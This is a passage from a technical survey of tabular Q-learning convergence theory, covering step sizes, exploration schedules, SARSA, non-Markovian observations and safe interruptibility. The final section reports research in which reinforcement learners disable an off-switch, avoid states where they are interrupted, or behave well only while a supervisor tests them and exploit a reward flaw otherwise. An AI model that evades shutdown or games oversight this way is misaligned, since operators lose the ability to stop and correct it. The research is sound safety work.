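Part of the sample requirement comes from Q-learning itself. The 2021 paper constructs a problem with four states and at most two actions per state in which Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations, even when a simulator supplies independent samples of every state-action pair. For some other methods, the exponent on 1/(1−γ) is only 3. The problem includes a state with two identical actions, where the maximum of the two noisy estimates is too high on average. With only one action per state, this overestimation disappears and the exponent for Q-learning falls to 3. The 2020 paper also achieves an exponent of 3 on a single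 trajectory, using a modified algorithm that reduces the variance of its updates.

These bounds also depend on well-chosen step sizes. Steps of 1/N, where N counts visits to an entry, satisfy both classical conditions but can be extremely slow. With one state, one action, no noise and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/N, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates. The rescaled steps 1/(1 + 0.1N) take 990, although both versions converge to the right answer with probability 1.

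Both of Li and colleagues' bounds use constant step sizes, which the learner must set in advance from quantities such as the number of samples and, for the 2020 bound, the mixing time. The 2020 paper also gives a step-size schedule that avoids this by estimating μ from visit counts.

### Guarantees for a whole run

A sample-complexity bound guarantees a small error with high probability at one chosen time, but it doesn't rule out large errors later. Suppose the probability of a large error at time t were 1/t, independently at each time. Large errors would become rarer but never stop, because these probabilities add up to infinity. If the probability were 1/t² instead, they would eventually stop.

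Qian and colleagues prove rates that hold along almost every run. For step sizes proportional to (t+3)^(−ν), with ν between 2/3 and 1, the squared error eventually falls faster than t^(−ζ) for any ζ below 3ν/2 − 1. At ν = 0.9, it eventually stays below t^(−0.34). The proof groups updates into blocks so that noise averages out within each block. It makes the total step size per block shrink over time because, if that total were constant, the grouped process would behave like an algorithm with constant steps, which generally doesn't converge.

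They also prove a concentration bound that holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound requires step sizes slightly smaller than 1/t, and its rate is slower than any power of t. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) criticises this rate as far from the true rate of 1/t for the squared error. But Qian and colleagues show that a rate this slow is unavoidable with their step sizes, even in a problem without noise. According to their survey, Agrawal and colleagues proved in 2026 that step sizes proportional to 1/t achieve the faster rate at all times, up to logarithmic factors, under somewhat different conditions.

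### Constant steps settle into a distribution

With a constant step size α, the estimates never stop fluctuating. Zhang and Xie show that the distribution of the estimates converges, and that its spread around Q* is proportional to √α for small α. If every state has a unique best action, the limiting distribution is approximately normal.

The distribution's mean is generally not Q* either. This bias is of order α when every state has a unique best action. If some state has two equally good best actions, it can be of order √α, which is much larger for small α. The bias comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target. If two tied actions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56σ on average, and σ shrinks only as √α. If one action is clearly better, small errors rarely change which estimate is larger. Zhang and Xie prove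 the √α bias for ties, assuming that the optimal value of the next state is random for every state-action pair.

Averaging the later estimates of a long run removes the fluctuations but leaves the bias. Making the step size 100 times smaller makes the bias 100 times smaller without ties, but only 10 times smaller with them. Zhang and Xie therefore combine averages from runs with step sizes α, 2α and 4α, using weights of about 6.83, −8.24 and 2.41. These weights sum to 1 and cancel both kinds of bias to leading order, so the user doesn't need to know whether there are ties. In their experiments, this worked on one problem with ties and one without, while a correction designed for the wrong case could increase the error.

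### When the observations are not Markovian

All these results assume the learner sees the full state. Often it sees only a summary, such as a sensor reading, and the next reading depends on earlier events that the summary leaves out.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) analyses Q-learning that treats such a summary as if it were the state. The estimates still converge with probability 1 if the behaviour policy is fixed, long-run averages exist, every visible pair keeps occurring, and a mild continuity condition holds. They converge to the solution of a Bellman equation whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the hidden histories. The error from ignoring the history has a long-run average of zero for any fixed table, so it disappears from the mean update.

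However, the behaviour policy determines which histories go into those averages. Suppose the learner always sees the same state and has two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0.4. Action b gives 1 if the previous action was a, and 0 otherwise. If the behaviour policy chooses a 80 percent of the time, b gives 0.8 on average, and at γ = 0.9 the estimates converge to 8 for b and 7.6 for a. A learner that then acts greedily always chooses b and receives nothing after the first step. If the behaviour policy had chosen a only 30 percent of the time, the learner would have preferred a and received 0.4 per step. Alternating between the two actions gives an average of 0.7 per step. In a fully observed table, visiting frequencies affect only how fast the learner learns, but here they also change which policy it learns. Adding the last action to the state would fix the problem.

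Chandak and colleagues also show that if knowing the full history changes the distribution of the next observation by at most ε in total variation distance, the limit is within ε/(1 − γ)² of the best values achievable with the full history. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the two-action example, ε is 0.8, so the bound is 80, which is too large to be informative on this scale.

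*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) adapts the Poisson method to evaluating a fixed policy when the data need not form a Markov chain. The method still works if predictions based on the whole past approach their long-run averages quickly enough.

*Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (Borkar, 2026) describes the limit using a "Markov mimic", a Markov chain whose transition probabilities match those of the real process given only its current value. Stochastic approximation driven by the real process behaves as if the mimic were driving it, apart from an error that vanishes over time.

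Borkar then drops the assumption that all runs share the same long-run averages. Without it, the mimic's states split into separate classes, and the limit depends on which class the run started in. Suppose a device enters one of two hidden modes at start-up, with equal probability, and stays there. An action's immediate reward averages 0.3 in one mode and 0.7 in the other. Each run's estimate of it converges to 0.3 or 0.7, not to the overall mean of 0.5. Even if the learner tries every action infinitely often, it can get data from the other mode only by restarting the device.

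## When the learner's current estimates choose the data

A fixed behaviour policy makes proofs easier, but few learners use one. Most compute their policy from the table they are still revising, usually with the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest current estimate. An error in the table then affects which data the learner collects, and therefore whether it ever corrects the error.

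Tabular Q-learning still converges when its current estimates choose the data, as long as coverage holds. Tsitsiklis's any-order theorem holds even if an adversary reads the whole table before choosing the next entry to update, and a learner that reads its own table is a special case. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and it doesn't cover SARSA, whose target depends on the next action.

### Why Q-learning's answer stays put

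Suppose the learner froze its table at Q and kept acting on it. Let d_Q(s,a) be the fraction of the time it would then spend on the pair (s,a). The mean update for that entry has the same form as under a fixed policy:

d_Q(s,a) [ (TQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket is the Bellman error, the gap between an entry and its average target. The learner's estimates now affect the visiting frequency as well as the Bellman error. But if every frequency is positive, Q* is still the only estimate for which the mean update is zero in every entry.

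The mean update also moves the entry with the largest error toward its correct value. Because T is a max-norm contraction, that entry's average target is always closer to the correct value than its current estimate is. The policy can shrink the mean update by rarely visiting the entry, but can't reverse its direction.

Lee and Na (2024) prove in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* that, if the visiting frequencies are positive and fixed, the solution of the mean-update equation approaches Q* exponentially fast from any starting table. They measure the error with a smooth polynomial whose weights are the inverses of these frequencies, so the measure would change if the frequencies changed with the table. The largest error is a more convenient measure when the learner chooses its own data, because its definition doesn't involve the frequencies.

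### Greedy lock-in

The argument fails if even one frequency is zero. Suppose action a is worth 1, action b is worth 0.5, and each ends the episode. The table has the correct value for b but a value of 0 for a. A learner that always acts greedily takes b, receives 0.5 and leaves the table unchanged. The Bellman error for a is 1, but its visiting frequency is 0, so its mean update is 0. The learner therefore chooses b forever and earns 0.5 less per episode than it would by choosing a. Its estimates have converged, but the estimate for a is wrong and the learner collects no data that would correct it.

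Starting with high estimates helps, but not reliably. If the estimate for action a starts at 2, the learner will try it. But if the reward for a is 2 or 0 with equal probability and the learner uses count-based steps of 1/N, then in half of all runs the first reward is 0, the estimate drops to 0, and the learner never tries a again.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) observe in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Q-learning and SARSA become the same algorithm under a greedy policy, and that this algorithm generally doesn't converge to the optimum. They also list some impressive successes that greedy learners achieved without a general guarantee, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling lifts and scheduling space shuttle work.

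### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Singh and colleagues define a class of policies that avoid lock-in but still end up greedy. A policy is GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions:

1. In every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the policy is greedy with respect to the current estimates, with probability 1.

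If SARSA follows a GLIE policy, its table provably converges to Q* and the policy itself converges to an optimal one. The same holds for Q-learning. The theorem also requires the two step-size conditions for each table entry, rewards with finite variance, and an environment in which every state is reachable from every other, which rules out traps.

One GLIE policy is ε-greedy with ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so the learner never stops exploring, even though ε goes to zero. The proof uses an extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma because each random choice affects the estimates and so affects later choices. With ε = c/n(s)², the sum would be finite and the learner would eventually stop trying actions that look inferior.

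A learner that explores infinitely often can still explore very rarely. With two actions and c = 0.5, the learner takes the action it ranks lower only about 3.6 times on average in a million visits to a state. In the lock-in example, about 8 percent of learners would not have tried action a after 10,000 visits, and nearly 3 percent would still not have tried it after a million.

The schedule has to count visits to each state separately. Suppose the learner reaches some state only by exploring, and ε falls as 1/t, where t is the total number of steps. Reaching the state and then trying an inferior-looking action there takes two exploratory choices, and the probability of making both is proportional to 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner eventually stops making this pair of choices. If each state has its own count, ε stays high in a rarely visited state.

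Step sizes need separate counts too, as they did for the entry visited only at times 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the learner shrinks its step sizes as 1/t and explores with probability 0.5/t, the step sizes for an action it always ranks lower add up to only about 0.4 on average over an infinite run.

Another GLIE policy is softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature τ that falls over time. Softmax chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), so a lower temperature favors actions with higher estimates more strongly. Singh and colleagues set τ = C/ln n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to the state and C is the gap between its highest and lowest action estimates. After n visits, the action with the lowest estimate is then 1/n as likely to be chosen as the action with the highest.

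### Why SARSA needs both conditions

The SARSA target is the Q-learning target plus a penalty for not choosing the best-looking next action:

r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The last term is never positive, and it is zero when the next action is greedy. Infinite exploration gives the Q-learning part the data it needs. As the policy becomes greedy, the expected value of the last term goes to zero, provided the estimates stay bounded.

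Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA's estimates are bounded by comparing it with two other learners that update the same entries in the same order. One uses the maximum over next actions and its estimates stay above SARSA's, while the other uses the minimum and its estimates stay below. Both learners' estimates are bounded, so SARSA's are too. The rest of the proof extends the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues to allow an extra error that fades to zero. In this case, the error is the expected penalty.

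If exploration stays constant, the penalty for exploring never disappears from SARSA's estimates. Suppose a single state has two actions, a with reward 1 and b with reward 0, both leading back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 takes action a 95 percent of the time. SARSA's estimates converge to 9.55 for a and 8.55 for b, while the optimal values are 10 and 9. Q-learning converges to 10 and 9 from the same data.

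Singh and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that rank the actions by estimated value and give each rank a fixed probability, as ε-greedy does. Under such a policy, SARSA's table converges to a unique limit. The proof relies on averaging by rank being non-expansive. The result doesn't cover softmax at a fixed temperature, because softmax probabilities depend on the sizes of the estimates as well as their ranks. Lee and Na note that the softmax average need not be non-expansive.

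If a learner that can't stop exploring ranks actions by these limiting values, it gets the highest reward possible under the fixed rank probabilities. To prove this, Singh and colleagues construct a second decision process in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions. Finding the best ranking is then an ordinary optimal control problem.

Ranking actions by Q* can be worse for a learner that keeps exploring. In a three-state example from the same paper, with γ = 0.9, going right from one state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the learner never explores. But going right leads to a state with a penalized action, which an exploring learner will sometimes take. If half of all actions are exploratory, going left is worth 58.8 and going right 58.6. SARSA learns to go left, while Q-learning still ranks going right higher.

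Convergence still requires step sizes that shrink to zero. Singh and colleagues call this somewhat self-contradictory, because the learner keeps giving up reward to explore long after it has stopped learning much from exploration.

### A rate for Q-learning that chooses its own data

Early convergence proofs for Q-learning allowed a wide range of policies but relied on step sizes that count visits to each entry, according to Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. Many later analyses dropped the counters but required a fixed behaviour policy. Liu and his co-authors prove a rate for tables with neither requirement. (The paper's main theorem concerns shared features and gives only convergence to a bounded set.)

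Their learner uses an ε-softmax policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows softmax, here at temperature 1. The random part gives every action in a state with m actions a probability of at least ε/m. Softmax alone gives a much weaker guarantee. At a temperature of 0.1, an action whose estimate is 1 below the best is about 22,000 times less likely than the best.

The theorem assumes that a uniformly random policy can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The step sizes are proportional to 1/(t + t₀)^ν, where 0.5 < ν ≤ 1. At ν = 1, the mean squared error eventually falls at least as fast as (ln t)/t if the constant of proportionality is large enough. At ν = 0.9, it falls almost as fast as t^(−0.8). The theorem doesn't give explicit values for the constants in its bounds, so it can't show how much slower learning gets as exploration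 decreases.

The proof considers the table after one full mean update:

(T′Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) + d_Q(s,a) [ (TQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a) ]

This map need not be a contraction, because two similar tables can lead to very different behaviour. In the lock-in example, suppose b's estimate is correct at 0.5 and the learner is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. If the estimate for a is 0.51, the learner takes action a 95 percent of the time, and the mean update raises the estimate to about 0.98. If it is 0.49, the learner takes action a only 5 percent of the time, and the estimate rises to about 0.52. The update has widened the gap between the two tables from 0.02 to about 0.46.

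But both estimates moved towards the correct value of 1, and convergence to Q* requires no more than that. Liu and colleagues call T′ a pseudo-contraction, because it shrinks the distance to Q* but not necessarily the distance between two arbitrary tables. The proof takes only a few lines. Let E be the largest error in the table. An entry's new value is a weighted average of its old value, with an error of at most E, and its target, with an error of at most γE. The weight on the target is d_Q(s,a), so the new error is at most

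[ 1 − (1 − γ) d_Q(s,a) ] E

As with a fixed policy, the factor for the whole table depends on the smallest frequency. The random part of the policy keeps that frequency above zero for every possible table.

The samples are still dependent, and the policy changes along the trajectory. Liu and colleagues look back some steps, as in proofs for a fixed policy. They then compare the real trajectory with a hypothetical one that keeps the policy from that earlier time. If the step sizes are small and the policy changes smoothly with the table, the two trajectories have similar distributions over the look-back period.

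### The weakest assumption about the environment

*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, by Nanda and Chen (who also wrote the average-reward analysis *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*), makes the constants explicit and drops the condition on periodic cycles. Its only assumption about exploration is that some policy can get from any state to any other. The learner never has to follow that policy, because if one exists, every policy that gives each action a positive probability can get from any state to any other too.

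The proof that this assumption is necessary uses an environment with one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0, so every correct value is 1. If some states can't reach all the others, there is a group of states that the learner can never leave. A learner that starts inside the group never updates any entry outside it, so an initial error there remains forever, whatever the step sizes. The whole table therefore may not converge to the correct values from some starting points, but the example doesn't show that behaviour suffers, because the learner doesn't need values for states it can't reach.

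For constant step size α, exploration rate ε and temperature τ, Nanda and Chen prove that the expected squared error after k steps is at most

3 ‖Q₀ − Q*‖² (1 − αc₁)ᵏ + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α)

where ‖Q₀ − Q*‖ is the largest error in the starting table. The first term shrinks geometrically. The other two are an error floor that smaller steps lower, as with a fixed policy. To get the expected error down to ξ, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ξ², up to logarithms, which is also the same dependence as for a fixed policy.

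Learner-dependent sampling increases the constants in the sample bound. Let λ = ε/m be the exploration floor, the smallest probability that the policy gives any action. Take a reference policy under which every state can be reached from every other, and modify the system so that it stays put with probability one half at each step. Let r be a number of steps after which this modified system could be in any state, wherever it started. The bound then contains the factor 1/λ^(4r+2).

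To see where such powers come from, consider a state that the learner reaches only by making r exploratory choices in a row. Trying an inferior-looking action there takes one more, so the frequency of that state-action pair can be as low as about λ^(r+1). The speed c₁ at which the initial error decays accounts for r + 1 of the exponent 4r + 2, and the noise accounts for the other 3r + 1. (The theorem prints the exponent in c₁ as r, but the paper's lemma on visiting frequencies and its sample bound both imply r + 1.)

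| r | Reduction in the guaranteed visiting frequency when exploration halves | Increase in the factor 1/λ^(4r+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 8 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 16,384 times |

The increases in the last column apply to an upper bound, so real learning may slow down much less. For a fixed policy, the best bounds grow only in inverse proportion to the rarest pair's frequency, which would mean a factor of 16 at r = 3. With λ = 0.05 and r = 3, the factor 1/λ^(4r+2) alone is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is useless for planning a training run. Nanda and Chen leave open the true lower bound for learners that choose their own data.

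The proof uses the Poisson equation, but the equation's solution now changes whenever the policy does. Most of the new work is bounding how much the solution changes when the policy changes slightly.

In their simulation, both learners converged, but the one that chose its own data was slower and varied more between runs than the one that followed a uniformly random policy. The simulation has 20 states in a ring and 10 actions per state. Nine actions stay put and give no reward, while the tenth moves to the next state and gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, the true values are 100 for moving and 99 for staying, but the initial estimates are 90 for moving and 100 for staying. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the learner that chooses its own data initially moves on only about 1 percent of steps, compared with 10 percent under the random policy.

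### Good estimates, imperfect behaviour

A learner that samples uniformly at random learns the values faster, but its behaviour during training never improves. If the policy follows the estimates, behaviour improves as well, though constant exploration leaves a gap. Nanda and Chen bound the difference between the value of the policy in use and the optimal value by

2γ/(1 − γ) × (largest error in the table) + 2ε/(1 − γ)² + τ ln m/(1 − γ)

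for softmax with m actions and rewards between −1 and 1. The first term shrinks as the estimates improve. The other two remain even if the table is perfect, because the learner still takes random actions and softmax still sometimes chooses inferior ones.

This bound is also loose. At γ = 0.9, with a perfect table, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.01 and two actions, it is about 2.07. With these settings, the actual gap is 0.045 in the single-state example where action a has reward 1 and action b has reward 0.

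In simulations with ε between 0.01 and 0.1, a smaller ε made the policy improve more slowly but end up closer to optimal. Someone who can switch off exploration after training avoids this trade-off, because acting greedily on an accurate table removes the ε and τ terms. A learner that must perform well during training needs exploration to decrease over time, as under GLIE. But Nanda and Chen's explicit bounds hold for constant ε and τ, and the guaranteed decay speed c₁ goes to zero with ε. Their single-step inequality allows changing parameters, so it could yield rates for particular schedules.

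### Why exact ε-greedy is harder to analyse

The two rates above are for ε-softmax, but practitioners more often use ε-greedy. The pseudo-contraction argument works for both, since it needs only a positive minimum frequency. The noise is harder to control under ε-greedy, because the policy can change abruptly after a tiny change in the table.

In the example with estimates near 0.5, moving a's estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 raises its probability from 5 to 95 percent under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. With the same ε and softmax at a temperature of 0.1, the probability rises only from about 48 to 52 percent. Small changes to the estimates therefore change the softmax policy only slightly, so the real trajectory stays close to one with a frozen policy. Under ε-greedy, any update can swap the probabilities of two nearly tied actions, however small the step size. Lowering the softmax temperature τ towards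 zero brings the problem back, because c₃ in the error bound is proportional to 1/τ².

This is a gap in the proofs, and there is no evidence that ε-greedy itself fails. In the ring environment, Nanda and Chen found that Q-learning still converged with exact ε-greedy at ε = 0.1, but not without exploration. Convergence in the limit also follows from the any-order theorem if coverage and the step-size conditions hold. Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with ε-greedy, but Liu and colleagues list a 2003 result by Even-Dar and colleagues that gives rates for any behaviour policy with count-based step sizes. The open case therefore appears to be exact ε-greedy with the step sizes that most practitioners use.

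## When a supervisor overrides the learner's actions

A supervisor, whether a person or a safety system, may make the learner execute a different action from the one it chose. Tabular Q-learning still converges to Q* if coverage holds, so it ends up preferring the same actions as if nobody had intervened. Ordinary SARSA lacks this guarantee, but changing one line of the algorithm provides it.

### The warehouse robot

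*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying a box in earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6, because the boxes outside matter more. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the unrewarded step of walking out, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so a robot that learns from these rewards stays indoors. The reward function was right for the task, but because of the interventions, the robot learned to neglect the more important job.

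Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour and leave the task as it was. During an interruption the robot follows a substitute policy, as if it had picked those actions itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s), the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is on the verge of a cliff
- π_INT, the policy that takes over, which might step back from the cliff
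- θₜ, the probability that the interruption takes effect at time t once something has called for it

If π is the learner's own policy, known as the base policy, the learner executes action a in state s with probability

θₜ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a|s)

Both I and θₜ are part of the agent, not its environment. θₜ is how often pressing the stop button works, not how often someone presses it.

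A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence θₜ that rises to 1 makes the following gap vanish with probability 1:

V*(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ) → 0

Here sₜ is the interrupted learner's state at time t. V* and V^π are the values of acting optimally and of following the base policy from that state, both without further interruptions. The learner should therefore end up acting as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version, which Orseau and Armstrong use for general computable environments, requires only that the average gap over time go to zero.

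### A state that SARSA learns to avoid

Their two-state example shows how a learner can fail this test. In state 1, action b earns a reward of 0.9 and keeps the learner there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a earns 1 again, but a supervisor often forces b, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first a still earns 1, the second step adds at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all later steps together add at most 0.5, for a total of at most 1.75. Always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because the supervisor never interrupts there. A learner that maximises the reward it receives therefore stays in state 1. If the interruptions stopped, its policy would be worth 0.2 less than the optimum, and more training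 wouldn't close that gap.

SARSA becomes this kind of learner. Its target uses the next action the learner executes, so its table converges to the values of the interrupted policy. As θ approaches 1, the value of state 2 becomes no more than that of the forced action there, which is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. So SARSA's value for a in state 1 is at most 1.5, while its value for b is 1.8.

Q-learning's target doesn't contain the next executed action. The supervisor therefore controls only which entry the learner updates, and Tsitsiklis's any-order theorem already covers that. If every pair keeps occurring and the step sizes meet the usual conditions, the table converges to Q*. If the base policy also becomes greedy in the limit, it becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task, as the definition requires. In the example, the forced actions in state 2 affect only the entry for b, and the entries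 for a in both states converge to 2. (This relies on separate entries, because with shared weights an update for one action changes the values of others.)

To repair SARSA, Orseau and Armstrong draw the next action in the target from the base policy instead of using the one the learner executes:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

They call this Safe-SARSA. In the earlier single-update example, the next state had estimates of 4 and 1, and forcing the second action lowered SARSA's target to 1.9. An ε-greedy Safe-SARSA learner with ε = 0.1 draws the first action 95 percent of the time, so its average target is about 4.47, whatever the supervisor does. As ε goes to zero, this average approaches Q-learning's target of 4.6. The mean update is the same as for SARSA without interruptions, so the table converges to Q* under the same conditions on exploration.

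### Why the stop button must sometimes fail

If the supervisor always forced action b in state 2, the learner would get no data about action a there, so θₜ can approach 1 in the limit but must stay below 1 at every step.

To try a blocked action, the learner has to explore on a visit when the interruption also fails. In Orseau and Armstrong's first schedule, the exploration probability is ε = c/√n(s) and the interruption probability is θ = 1 − c′/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The probability that the learner explores and the interruption fails is therefore cc′/n(s). The sum of this probability over visits is infinite, so the learner never stops trying the action. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, this guarantees about 7 tries on average in a million visits. If the probability of a failed interruption shrank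 as 1/n(s) instead, the sum would be finite and the tries could stop.

The second schedule depends only on elapsed time:

ε = c/ln t and θ = 1 − c′/ln t

It has to be this slow because the learner may need many exploratory steps in a row to reach some state, and an interruption at any of them could turn it back. The probability of k uninterrupted exploratory steps in a row shrinks as a power of 1/ln t, and the sum of these probabilities over time is infinite for every k. If exploration and failed interruptions instead both became rarer as t^(−0.1), six such steps in a row would have a probability of about t^(−1.2). The sum would then be finite, so the learner might eventually stop reaching that state.

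With c′ = 1, about 7 percent of interruptions still fail after a million steps, and nearly 5 percent after a billion. Reaching 1 percent would take about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. Lowering c′ to 0.1 reduces the failure rate to 0.7 percent after a million steps, but the learner then gets correspondingly less data about blocked actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such schedules cover the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether some guarantees would survive if θ rose faster.

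For a machine that can injure people, a stop button that fails once in 14 presses is unacceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility for AI agents much more broadly, requiring that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the mechanism. An operator who insists on being able to intervene at any point must give up the convergence guarantee for the actions that the override always blocks.

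Even when coverage holds, the guarantee applies only in the limit. In the two-state example, suppose the forced action leads back to state 1, the learner explores with ε = 0.1, and interruptions work 99 percent of the time. If Q-learning's estimate for a in state 2 starts at 0, the highest estimate there is 0.9, for b. The estimate for a in state 1 is then 1.45, less than the 1.8 for b, so Q-learning avoids state 2 just as SARSA does. To correct this, it must try a in state 1, avoid being interrupted, and then try a in state 2, which happens about once in 40,000 decisions in state 1.

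### Supervisors who inspect the policy

Some supervisors consider more than the current state. For example, they might test the learner's policy in a simulator before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model such cases with the modified-action MDP. It adds a function P_A(a|π,s) to an ordinary MDP, which gives the probability that the learner executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting action distribution the empirical policy. The model also covers damaged motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware.

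A learner can avoid modifications to its actions in two ways. It can steer towards states where modifications constrain it less, for example by disabling an off-switch, or it can choose a policy that doesn't trigger them, for example by behaving well whenever the supervisor tests it. Langlois and Everitt call the reasons to do these an adversarial state incentive and an adversarial policy incentive, respectively.

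In an ordinary MDP, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. With modified actions, they come apart.

| Objective | Algorithm | What it aims at or converges to | Incentives to avoid modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | The best policy given the modifications | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Q* of the unmodified MDP | None |
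| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa (the same update as Safe-SARSA) | Q* of the unmodified MDP | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa (ordinary SARSA) | Values that include later modifications, if a solution exists | State only |

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for the last three rows, assuming coverage, the usual step-size conditions and, for both versions of SARSA, a policy that becomes greedy. They warn that ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee coverage here, because the supervisor may cancel the exploratory actions. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that earn more reward, have no such theorem and can get stuck at a local optimum.

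Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive because its target includes the modified next action, while its greedy step compares current actions as if it could execute any of them. This mismatch can leave it without a solution. In one example with γ = 0.9, action A earns 2 and action B earns −2, and both end the episode. Action C earns 1 and the episode continues. If the policy always picks C, the supervisor replaces C with B. For a learner that always picks A, C looks better because it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the learner always picks C, its value falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so A looks better again. No mixture of the actions is a solution either.

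### An agent under test

Langlois and Everitt compared the objectives in an environment they built, where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Its choice fails 10 percent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and forces it to abort if the policy exploits the flaw in simulation. Aborting earns −3.

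Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted ten million steps each. The expected rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
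| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and completing the task honestly would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy needed far more data than the others, but it found a policy that behaves well only when tested. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns that the reward function is flawed.

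These results also correct the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which attributes safe interruptibility to off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because its target uses an action from the learner's current policy, yet, like Q-learning, it ignores overrides. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since if on-policy means learning the value of the policy that generates the data, Virtual Sarsa stops being on-policy as soon as someone overrides it. But the on-policy/off-policy distinction still doesn't explain why Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are both on-policy, respond differently to overrides.

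A further test supports Langlois and Everitt's view. The supervisor favours whichever of three actions, which earn rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always propose the best action and average a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learns to propose mostly the worst action and averages 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities directly, splits its proposals between the actions that earn 1 and 0 and averages −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

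### The cost of ignoring overrides

A learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. In another grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace 90 percent of the agent's choices. In Langlois and Everitt's slightly modified versions of the two grids, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off-switch. (With a fixed step size in the off-switch grid, individual Virtual Sarsa runs still fluctuated between strategies.)

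The same indifference prevents a learner from preparing for interruptions that it could predict. If an operator stops a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the robot should put down whatever it is carrying before then. Orseau and Armstrong note that handling predictable interruptions may need a completely different solution, because their learner acts as though no interruption will ever come.

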